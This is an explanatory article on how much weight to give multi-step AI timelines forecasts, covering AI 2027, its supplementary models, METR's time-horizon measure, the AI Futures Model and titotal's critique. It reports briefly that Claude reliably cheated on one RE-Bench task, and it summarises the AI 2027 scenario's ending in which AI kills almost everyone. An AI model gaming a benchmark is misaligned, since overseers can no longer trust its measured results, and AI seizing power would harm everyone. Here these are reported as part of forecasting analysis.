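# How much weight to give short AI timelines forecasts built on many subjective inputs

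## What is an AI timelines forecast, and when is it evidence?

An AI timelines forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which artificial intelligence reaches a stated level of ability, such as doing all the coding at a leading AI company, with some probability left for "never". The simplest method is trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. An experienced forecaster may also read the arguments and estimate the probabilities directly. Some of the best-known forecasts of very capable AI within a few years come from models with many steps and many subjective inputs, which are numbers estimated by judgement because nobody had measured them. People disagree about whether a reader learns more from such a model than from a trend line or a forecaster's direct estimate.

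Press reports tend to reduce the distribution to a single year, which may be the median or the mode. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. The mode is the single most likely year. The two differ because a milestone that AI has not yet reached cannot arrive in the past but may take decades, which skews the distribution. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 gives 10% to 2026, 18% to 2027, 13% to 2028 and 9% to 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, although the forecaster sees an 82% chance that the milestone will not arrive that year. The median is the end of 2029.

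### AI 2027: the story, the model and the forecast

Much of the confusion over one famous forecast comes from this gap. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on April 3, 2025, describes how AI might overtake people at every cognitive task within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with his AI Futures Project colleagues Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain comes close to automating all its coding in early 2027, its AIs then speed up AI research, and superintelligence follows in about a year. The story has two endings. In the one its writers thought more likely, the companies race on and AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

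*AI 2027* is a scenario, which describes one possible future in detail rather than giving a distribution over many. Each added detail makes the whole less probable. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland said that the team chose what it thought most likely on the large questions, then had to fill in details it knew were improbable. He recalled that the exact goals the story gives its AIs had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. When the writing began in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median was 2027. His median had moved later by publication, but setting the story in 2028 or 2029 would have meant redoing much of it, so the team kept the date. In a note added to the front page in November 2025, the team said that 2027 had been its most likely year and that its members' medians were somewhat later.

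The numbers are in a supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which presents two models of when a company would first have a "superhuman coder". Forecasters from the firm FutureSearch contributed their own estimates. Each April 2025 result below is a median with the range to which the forecaster gave 80% probability.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
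| Model 1: extend the time horizon trend | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Model 2: benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All-things-considered forecast | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

A computer produces a model's output by running the model many times, each time drawing every input from the range its author chose. The all-things-considered forecast in the bottom row is what the person believes after adjusting that output for whatever the model leaves out. Lifland's two models gave him 2027 and 2028, yet he forecast 2030. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), he explained that he had put some weight on the model being conceptually flawed or missing factors, and some on other methods that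 gave later dates. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch praised the other authors' work, but he and his colleagues forecast 2033. Adjustments can also make a date earlier. In January 2026 Lifland set one of his dates a year and a half later than the output of the newer AI Futures Model, which had replaced the 2025 models a month before, and another a year and a half earlier.

For all these figures, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or AI companies, and no serious disruption to supply chains. Headlines leave out these assumptions. A reader who thinks a slowdown is likely should expect later dates than theirs, even if every input is right.

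Early in 2026 the Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers reported that the authors had pushed back their doomsday. The AI Futures Project pointed out that the articles had compared the old mode, 2027, with the new model's output when every input was set to its median. That output comes from a single run and can differ a good deal from the median of many runs. The authors' views had moved later, but the comparison overstated the shift. They conceded that the mistake was easy to make, since they had not shown their old medians prominently.

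### Milestones that do not line up

A date means little without the event it belongs to, and this group has forecast several.

Lifland and Jurkovic's April 2025 definition of a superhuman coder (SC) is the strictest. An AI company has an SC if, with 5% of its computing budget, it could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent on average doing the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition excludes deciding which experiments are worth running.

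The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) originally defined the Automated Coder (AC) as an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) describe AC as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must also have "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and learning from experiments. The threshold is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) must match or beat the best human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work, not just AI research.

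The SC and AC are different milestones. The AC definition doesn't include the SC's factor of 30. A company might also prefer its AIs to its engineers while the engineers were still better at some tasks, because the AIs did so much more of the work. So given the same progress, the AC would probably arrive before the SC, and comparing an SC forecast from 2025 with an AC forecast from 2026 will understate any shift towards later dates and overstate any shift towards earlier ones. The gaps between later milestones are also guesses. In April 2025, Lifland got his median for TED-AI, 2031, by adding a year to his median for the SC.

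### The time horizon

Most of these forecasts rely on a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring an AI's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the AI completes with 50% success. OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

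METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt well over a hundred self-contained tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, a falling S-shape, to the agent's successes. If t is the human time for a task, the fitted chance of success is

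p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

where a reflects the agent's general ability and b how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 50% gives a horizon of T50 = e^(a/b). Setting it to 80% gives T80 = T50 × 4^(−1/b), so with b equal to 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one. The same AI thus has a short horizon or a long one depending on the reliability asked of it. The first model of Lifland and Jurkovic starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

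The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often mistake it for the length of time an AI can work unattended. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a human. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's humans also start each task without context, as a new hire would, so an AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what someone who knows the project does in a day.

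The doubling time in METR's time horizon trend is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through METR's calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individuals would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, so at a doubling time of seven months it would move a date read off the trend by only eight or nine months.

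*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that, for AIs, tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal steps on METR's chart don't represent equal increases in difficulty, and some of the fast past growth may have come from the range where difficulty barely rises.

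Meanwhile, the best models have been getting too capable for the tasks to measure reliably. METR (2026) found in March that its results had become more sensitive to choices of analysis, and that correcting one modelling mistake cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. By May it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced a new version of the task set in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker where the work calls for judgement. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results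 useful.

Even a perfect measurement of time horizon would not give a forecaster a date, because the forecaster must also decide what horizon an AI needs to count as an Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this threshold is unclear, and that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

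### Weak and strong evidence

Something is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic, and it is simplest with odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

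Suppose a reader gives a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, to the hypothesis that an Automated Coder arrives before 2030. She learns something that had a 60% chance of happening if the hypothesis is true and a 40% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 4 and her probability rises to 27%. If she had instead learned something with a 50% chance if the hypothesis is true and a 5% chance if it is false, the ratio would have been 10, the odds 10 to 4, and her probability 71%. Only the ratio determines how much her odds change, so the first item is weaker evidence even though it was more likely than the second whether or not the hypothesis was true.

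The publication of a model with a median of 2028 is evidence that AI of this kind is close only to the extent that the group was more likely to arrive at that number if it is close than if it is decades off. If they would have produced much the same model either way, the ratio of those two probabilities is near 1 and the publication is little evidence, however detailed the model is. If a reader has already adjusted her view after seeing METR's chart, adjusting it again because a forecast repeats the chart would count the same evidence twice.

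The same arithmetic applies when events surprise forecasters. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues used a METR report to estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model's distributions had assigned a probability of under 4% to a speed-up that large by then. If the figure is right, the odds favouring a rival view that had assigned it 20% over the model would rise more than fivefold. But METR's own estimate of the total speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, and the figure could be surprising because it is mistaken, which brings the ratio closer to 1.

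The date produced by the model behind *AI 2027* is hard to assess because it mixes measured data, a structure that connects the data to the date, and the authors' opinion. The 15-minute starting horizon and the past doubling times are data, which a reader can get directly from METR. The structure is an argument, which a reader can check by reasoning, that a superhuman coder arrives once the horizon passes some threshold, with allowances for cost, speed and AI's own help with the research. The threshold is opinion. Lifland put it at 10 years of human work, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, and Jurkovic put it at a month and a half, about 80 times less. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which they thought unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

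Working through the model's structure seems to have taught even people close to it something they didn't already believe. Lifland's median for AGI was 2035 in mid-2024. Early versions of the model gave earlier dates than he expected, and by December his median was 2032. Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 and named the benchmarks-and-gaps argument as his main reason. But he added that the argument probably convinced him because events such as the slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, had already shaped his intuitions. A reader who knows the measured trend faces the same mixture of argument and prior intuition in such a forecast, and has to decide which parts should change her view and by how much.

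## How does a multi-step model turn judgements into a date?

Lifland and Jurkovic built both of their April 2025 models the same way. They estimated how many months of progress separated the AI of early 2025 from a superhuman coder if research continued at its 2024 pace. They then shortened that estimate because AI would speed up the research, and subtracted about another month because companies have better models in house than they have released.

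### Extending the time horizon trend

The simpler model starts from the best 80% time horizon of early 2025 and counts how many times it must double to reach the horizon of a superhuman coder. The date then depends on how long each doubling takes. The ranges in brackets below are 80% ranges.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon at 80% success | 15 minutes | same | Measured by METR |
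| Time for the first doubling | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | same | Judged, from several fitted trends |
| Chance of exponential, superexponential or subexponential growth | 45%, 45%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 10% | Judged |
| Change in each successive doubling time, unless growth is exponential | 10% | same | Judged |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) | Judged |
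| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | same | Judged, from price trends |
| Companies' lead over their public models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | same | Judged |
| Speed-up of algorithmic research from a superhuman coder | 8.5 times (2.5 to 40) | 5.5 times (2 to 20) | Judged |

Only the 15-minute figure is a measurement. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months after weighing several fitted trends, none of which gave that figure. METR had found doubling times of seven months since 2019, 3.5 months from 2024 onwards (based on few models), and 2.5 months on another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

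The required horizon is less closely tied to data. Lifland first judged that an AI would need a horizon of about six months on the real work of an AI company. He raised this to ten years for METR's tasks because they give better feedback than real work, and because the people METR timed were not the best in the field and didn't know the code. Jurkovic pointed out that METR's human testers scored a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI might beat people at many coding tasks long before its horizon reached years.

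Both forecasters count in working time, with 160 hours to a month and 2,000 to a year. Jurkovic's month and a half is therefore 240 hours, which is 960 times 15 minutes, or just under ten doublings. Lifland's ten years is about 16.3 doublings. If growth is exponential, every doubling takes 4.5 months, so Jurkovic's ten take 45 months and Lifland's 16.3 take 73.

If growth is superexponential, each doubling takes a fraction a less time than the one before. The first takes T0, the next T0(1 − a), the next T0(1 − a)², and so on. Summing this geometric series gives the time for n doublings:

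T(n) = T0 × (1 − (1 − a)^n) / a

With T0 at 4.5 months and a at 0.1, ten doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.349) / 0.1, or about 29 months, instead of the 45 they would take at a constant doubling time. Lifland's 16.3 doublings take 37 months instead of 73. The total never exceeds T0/a, here 45 months, however large n is. On this curve, the time horizon therefore crosses every finite threshold within 45 months of the start and becomes infinite at that point.

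The 10% figure comes from a rough intuition. The *AI 2027* website suggests that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week, because few extra skills are needed. The blogger and computational physicist titotal (2025) checked the arithmetic in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Each of those jumps is about six doublings, and 0.9 to the sixth power is about a half. But titotal doubted the intuition, because an amateur can get through a week's coding job by following tutorials, whereas a year's job requires experience, and AI has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

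Next comes the speed-up. Jurkovic guessed that AI tools were already making algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster, and the model starts from a factor of about 1.1. As AI gets closer to a superhuman coder, the factor climbs to the value in the last row of the table. If v0 is the starting factor, v1 the final one and x the fraction of the journey completed, the authors meant to use

v(x) = 1 + (v0 − 1) × ((v1 − 1) / (v0 − 1))^x

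They attributed half of AI progress to growth in computing power, which better coders would not speed up, so the overall pace is the average of v and 1. The program simulates one day at a time. On the first day, AI makes 1.05 days' worth of progress at the 2024 pace. This slightly raises x and therefore v, so AI makes slightly more progress the next day. The program stops when AI has made all the required progress.

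The published code left out the subtraction and addition of 1. Lifland's inputs should have given a speed-up factor of 1.87 halfway to a superhuman coder, but the code gave 3.06. titotal pointed out the error, and correcting it moved the median about nine months later. The speed-up as published roughly halved the wait. With Lifland's medians and exponential growth, progress that would take 77 months at the 2024 pace, including four for cost and speed, takes a little over 40. The AI Futures Project gives the resulting dates as September 2028 for exponential growth and January 2027 for superexponential growth. Because the speed-up applies to every run, progress accelerates over calendar time even in the "exponential" runs.

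### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland gives more weight to the benchmarks-and-gaps model than to the one that extends the time horizon trend. When extending the trend, he had to set the threshold high enough to allow for everything METR's tasks leave out. The benchmarks-and-gaps model includes a separate estimate of how long each of those omissions would take to overcome.

The forecast begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, which include writing scripts to train AI models and making their code run faster. People given eight hours had a median score of 0.66, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about 0.6 when allowed to keep the best of several attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks, dropping one on which an AI could succeed by luck and another on which Claude reliably cheated. They called the benchmark saturated at a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought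 the best human would average.

They then fitted a logistic curve to the record scores, and it reached 1.5 during 2026. A logistic curve levels off at a ceiling, which is hard to estimate from data that haven't levelled off yet, so they assumed a ceiling of about 2.0. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, it came out close to the scores AI already had.

The simulation's code contains no RE-Bench data and does not use the fit to that data directly. Instead, each forecaster gave a range of dates for saturation: September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland, and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. Lifland told titotal that the fit had informed these ranges, but the step that seems to rest most on measurement still depends on the forecasters' judgement.

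The step after saturation is a shorter version of the time horizon step. Lifland guessed that an AI able to saturate RE-Bench would succeed at 60% of eight-hour tasks. METR had found that requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortens the horizon about fivefold, so he estimated that requiring 80% instead of 60% would shorten it about 3.5-fold, to about two and a half hours. The horizon then has to grow to between two and four weeks of work, on projects that change up to 10,000 lines of code and come with clear instructions and automatic tests. Lifland's median estimate for this step is 18 months.

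The gaps that remain are direct estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace. FutureSearch's figures combine the views of two forecasters.

| What the AI must also do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Manage without tests, from a vague description | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handle several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
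| Do the specific work of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Become 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many copies as there are engineers | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Overcome anything not on the list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 24.5 | 16.6 | 61.9 |

Lifland's second figure is an example of how he arrived at such numbers. He guessed that removing RE-Bench's constant feedback would set AI back by 1 to 18 months. Removing that feedback might cover only a fraction of the distance to tasks whose results are really hard to judge, so he multiplied by 2 to 10. But he thought an AI that had come this far would already have closed at least half of the gap, so he also multiplied by 10% to 50%. He asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges, and it gave 0.8 to 45 months, which he used because it seemed "roughly right".

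He had more data for speed and cost, but his estimate still depended on how he used it. The research group Epoch AI had found that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark. From this and some RE-Bench results, Lifland got a range of about four months to a year and a half, then widened it twice, ending with one month to four years. In December 2025 the authors noted a mistake in how he had combined speed with cost. Without the mistake, the same data would have given him about 8 or 23 months, compared with the 6.9 months in the table.

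To get a date, the program adds the gaps to the horizon step, applies the speed-up and counts forward from saturation. It also halves the growth of computing power from 2029, because the forecasters doubted that investment could keep rising so fast.

### From ranges to a distribution

So far each input has been a single number, but the published forecasts are distributions. The authors gave most inputs an 80% range and assumed a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the input follows a bell curve. This suits quantities that can't be negative and that a forecaster knows only to within some factor. The median is the geometric mean of the two ends of the range, so the ratio of the top to the median equals the ratio of the median to the bottom. Lifland's range for speed and cost is 1 to 48 months, so his median is the square root of 48, or about 6.9 months.

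The long upper tail makes the average for this gap, about 22 months, much higher than the median. When a model adds several such inputs, a single very long delay can make up most of the sum, so the median of the total is higher than the sum of the medians. The 24.5 months in the table is therefore not the median of Lifland's distribution for all the gaps together.

The program runs thousands of times with freshly drawn inputs, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, it also picks the shape of the growth curve at random, according to the stated probabilities. One run might combine a doubling time of three months with superexponential growth and short gaps, and reach a superhuman coder in 2026. Another might combine a doubling time of eight months with exponential growth and a four-year delay due to cost, and reach one in the 2040s. The probability of a superhuman coder by the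 end of 2027 is the share of runs in which one has arrived by then.

The authors gave the gaps a correlation of 0.7, because if one of these abilities proves hard for AI, the others probably will too. If the gaps were drawn independently, long ones would tend to offset short ones, and the forecast would look more certain than the authors were. But some inputs had no range. In April, every run used a starting horizon of 15 minutes and a change per doubling of 10%. Lifland gave the change per doubling a range in May.

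Running the program more times reduces the noise from random sampling, but it can't correct a range that the forecaster made too narrow. The spread of dates comes from the forecaster's uncertainty about the inputs and doesn't measure how far off such forecasts have been in the past.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model (AIFM), which replaced both April models in December 2025, has 33 parameters. Its main measure of progress is effective compute: the computing power a company would need to match a given AI using the training methods of a fixed date. If C is the computing power used in training and S is the efficiency of the software, effective compute is

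E = C × S

A company that uses ten times the computing power and methods three times as efficient has raised its effective compute 30-fold.

Lifland told AXRP the reason for this change. Spending on chips and the hiring of researchers can't keep growing at their present rates for long, and as that growth slowed, a trend plotted against time would bend downwards even if AI had become no harder to improve. The trend would bend upwards once AI did much of the research. Plotting ability against effective compute separates the effect of a given amount of progress on ability from the speed of that progress.

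The model has three stages, which end with the Automated Coder, the Superhuman AI Researcher and superintelligence respectively. The first stage uses the time horizon only to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The next doubling of the horizon requires some number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more effective compute, and each later doubling requires d times as many as the one before. This is the April formula with d in place of 1 − a and orders of magnitude in place of months. The forecaster must also choose the horizon at which an AI counts as an Automated Coder.

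Lifland now gives superexponential growth a probability of about 90%, up from 45%. In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, he argues that AI will eventually beat people at coding tasks of every length, which would make its horizon infinite, and that exponential growth never reaches infinity. He also argues that planning, breaking a problem down and noticing mistakes are useful in all long tasks, so an AI that improves at these skills improves at many long tasks at once. He thinks extending the horizon from one minute to two depends more on many separate pieces of knowledge.

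The conclusion depends on what the time horizon measures. The April supplement expressed doubt that horizons would ever be infinite, because METR scores whether an AI succeeds, not whether it does better than a person. In his later argument, Lifland requires the AI to work at least as fast as people do, which allows it more time on longer tasks. Even if he is right about the eventual shape, the curve could stay close to exponential for years before turning upwards. He told AXRP that the two biggest limitations of using time horizons were the difficulty of setting this shape and disagreement over the horizon an Automated Coder needs.

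To choose d, he estimated how hard some jumps were relative to others, then worked out what d each comparison implied. Comparing the jump from one hour to four with the jump from one week to four implied a d of 0.93. Comparing the jump from one week to four with the jump from one year to four implied 0.7. He settled on a median of 0.92, partly because 0.7 fitted METR's past data poorly, though he says his belief in superexponential growth hardly depends on those data.

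The date depends on how fast effective compute grows, which the model calculates from coding labour, computing power for experiments, and research taste. Coding labour, L, combines people and AI. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, but the tasks substitute poorly for one another, so those that still need people hold up the rest. Adding coders also brings diminishing returns: four times as many are worth about as much as the original team working twice as fast. If K is the computing power available for experiments, also adjusted for diminishing returns, the rate at which a company gets through experiments is

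X = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here α sets the relative importance of computing power and labour, and ρ sets how easily each can replace the other. The median estimate for ρ is −0.155, and because it is negative, even unlimited coding labour could not raise X above a ceiling set by K. Nobody knows how high that ceiling is, and the authors' 90% range for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research runs from a factor of 2 to a factor of 201.

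Research effort, R, is the number of experiments multiplied by their average value, which depends on research taste, T. Software efficiency then grows according to an equation that economists use for the growth of knowledge:

R = T × X

dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × R

Dividing the second equation by S gives a growth rate of R/S^β. If β is above zero, better software takes more effort to keep improving at the same rate. But better software also raises R, because it increases effective compute, which lets AI do more of the coding and improves its taste. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

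The April model had neither K nor β, so if AI doubled the speed of research in the model, software efficiency grew twice as fast forever. The AI Futures Project says it hadn't realised it was assuming this. It compared runs using Lifland's median inputs and found that modelling the computing power for experiments delayed the superhuman coder by about a year. Diminishing returns and a smaller speed-up from AI along the way delayed it by about two more years.

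The second stage covers the time from an Automated Coder to a Superhuman AI Researcher, and depends mainly on taste. The model gives the median researcher at an AI company a taste of 1 and someone at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7. AI climbs this scale as effective compute grows, replacing the researchers it overtakes. The estimate of how fast it climbs is based on how quickly AI passed through the human range on other measures. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't separate taste from coding, so it makes no forecast of what happens after this point.

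In the third stage AI does all the research, and the question is whether each improvement brings the next one sooner. Suppose that only taste improves, while computing power and coding stay fixed. If taste doubles m times for every doubling of effective compute, each doubling of research speed takes b times as long as the one before, where

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

With the median inputs, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248, so b is about 1.2 and each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. In 38% of runs b is below 1, and progress accelerates through better taste alone. In the other runs AI can still reach superintelligence, because the company's computing power keeps growing. Superintelligence here means AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is at least twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on this stage than on the date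 of the Automated Coder, because so few people have studied the process.

As in April, the authors had data for only some of the inputs. The present doubling time is a judgement about which fitted trend will last, and Lifland had moved his median for it from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6. The horizon an Automated Coder needs, the taste it will have and the value of d are further from any measurement. With Lifland's inputs, the model's median date for an Automated Coder was late 2030.

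### Why include a factor nobody has measured?

Lifland would have liked more of the model to rest on data. In a reply to titotal's critique, he said that this wasn't feasible while including all the highly relevant factors, and that it was important to make a best guess at how each one affects the forecast. A forecaster who leaves a factor out still assumes a value for it. Someone who extends METR's line to some threshold assumes that d is 1, that growing help from AI will have no effect, and that computing power and staff will grow as they did in the past. The AI Futures Project thinks all of these assumptions are probably wrong. It expects slower growth in computing power and staff to bend the line down, and AI's help with research to bend it up.

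The April model supports this argument. It left out diminishing returns to research, which amounted to assuming there were none, and its authors later concluded that the resulting date was too early.

The AI Futures Project also argues that people can't avoid acting on some forecast. Someone who goes to law school because AI is too speculative to consider has in effect assumed that AI won't soon make the degree worthless. Since the alternative to modelling is intuition, the group thinks that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Writing the guesses down also lets other people see and replace them, as any visitor to the AIFM's website can. A simulation also produces predictions about the next year or two that people can check against events.

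According to titotal, forecasters who make a model more complicated have to justify the additions, or they risk building in the answer they want. METR had 11 data points at the time. By titotal's count, the full equation for the time horizon model had nine parameters, and the benchmarks-and-gaps model added about five more. Both models still left out the supply of training data, regulation and much else that affects progress. A forecaster who wanted to include everything would also have to know how the factors interact. METR's researchers had looked at the same data and declined to fit anything more complicated than an exponential.

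Lifland is right that leaving a factor out is also a guess, but an explicit guess isn't always better than the default. Including a factor helps when the forecaster knows which way it moves the forecast and roughly how much. Growth in computing power is a good candidate, because someone can estimate the limits on money and chips. The shape of the time horizon curve is a much weaker candidate. Lifland's arguments give a reason to expect d to be below 1, but little indication of how far below. An infinite horizon would be about 14 times as many orders of magnitude away as the next doubling if d were 0.93 throughout, but about three times as many if it were 0.7.

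## How much do the guessed inputs decide the answer?

One way to learn how much a guess matters is to change it and run the model again. In June 2025, titotal did this with the April models, ran their equations backwards, and checked the written description against the code. Lifland replied the same day for himself and Kokotajlo, and the AI Futures Project published a much longer response late in the year. After the team addressed errors found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, the time horizon model's median forecast moved more than two years later. The team still defended its assumption of superexponential growth, which titotal had criticized most strongly.

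### A curve that ends after 45 months

The April model's superexponential curve becomes infinite after T0/a, or 45 months. titotal objected that this formula contains neither the horizon AI has now nor the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Even if AI started with a horizon of a nanosecond and needed one of a trillion years, the curve would get there before the end of 2029. The equation breaks down after the 45 months, giving a complex number for 2030.

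The effect is already large at the values the forecasters used. On the exponential curve, AI takes 28 months longer to reach Lifland's threshold of 10 years than Jurkovic's threshold of a month and a half. On the superexponential curve, it takes less than 8 months longer. Lifland's whole 80% range for the threshold, from one month to 1,200 years, spans 62 months on the exponential curve and 13 on the superexponential one. Lifland and Jurkovic could disagree widely about what a superhuman coder needs and still both get a median of 2027, partly because they gave similar weight to the superexponential curve.

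A Reddit user tested the published code by lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026. The change adds almost 36 doublings. At 4.5 months each, these delay the exponential runs by more than 13 years, before counting any help from AI. They delay the superexponential runs by only about eight months, so the peak hardly moved. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, defends the forecast against many of titotal's objections but agrees that this result shows a fault. The altered model still produced a 5.8% chance of a superhuman coder in 2025, which nobody would accept if AI could only manage tasks of 15 nanoseconds.

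The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because doublings take longer when AI is less capable. Under this rule, if the curve starts 36 doublings below 15 minutes, the first doubling takes about 16 years and the curve ends after about 163 years instead of 45 months.

That deals with the nanoseconds. It doesn't deal with the thresholds, because from the real starting point the curve still passes every threshold within 45 months. Lifland accepts that AI's horizon will probably become infinite at some point, and he offers a thought experiment in support. Suppose a company's programmers worked 100 times as fast as they do now. In the time a normal programmer gets for a task, they could make 100 independent attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and they can tell when one has worked, their chance of success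 is

1 − (1 − p)^100

This is above 80% once p reaches 2%. These programmers therefore have an infinite 80% horizon unless p falls below about 2% on very long tasks. He expects superintelligence to be at least as good as they are.

titotal thinks it unreasonable for horizons to shoot up to infinity, since a person with an unimaginable number of years could accomplish a great deal. The AI Futures Project puts some of this kind of disagreement down to two meanings of "time horizon". If the horizon measures how difficult a task is in itself, there may always be tasks too difficult for any AI. If it only measures how long people take, an AI that can do everything people can do has no limit. The second meaning is closer to what METR measures, and on that meaning Lifland's argument is reasonable. But it is about AI far better than any programmer, and it gives no reason for the horizon to become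 infinite after 45 months and not after 145.

The length of the wait depends on the shrink rate, a. titotal called it one of the most influential numbers in the model and objected that the April version gave it no range. With Lifland's other medians, and before any speed-up from AI, a shrink rate of 5% gives 51 months to a superhuman coder, 10% gives 37, and 20% gives 22. When Lifland gave the rate a range in May, the median date moved by only one month. The rate could still be important, because a range on both sides of 10% makes some runs faster and others slower, which can leave the median almost unchanged while the early and late dates move further apart.

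### Running the model backwards

The simulation starts in 2025, but its equations have no special connection to that year, so titotal ran them in reverse to see what they implied about the past. As published, the factor by which AI speeds up algorithmic research was

v(x) = v0 × (v1 / v0)^x

where x is the fraction of the way to a superhuman coder. Before the starting date x is negative, and the factor falls towards zero. titotal found that it was about 0.6 in 2022, compared with 1.1 in 2025, as if AI tools had once been slowing researchers down. It also implied that research had become more than half as fast again in three years, far more than Jurkovic's guess of 3% to 30%. By titotal's calculation, an equation of this form could only give 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025 if the speed-up from a superhuman coder were about 1.17. Jurkovic's median was 5.5.

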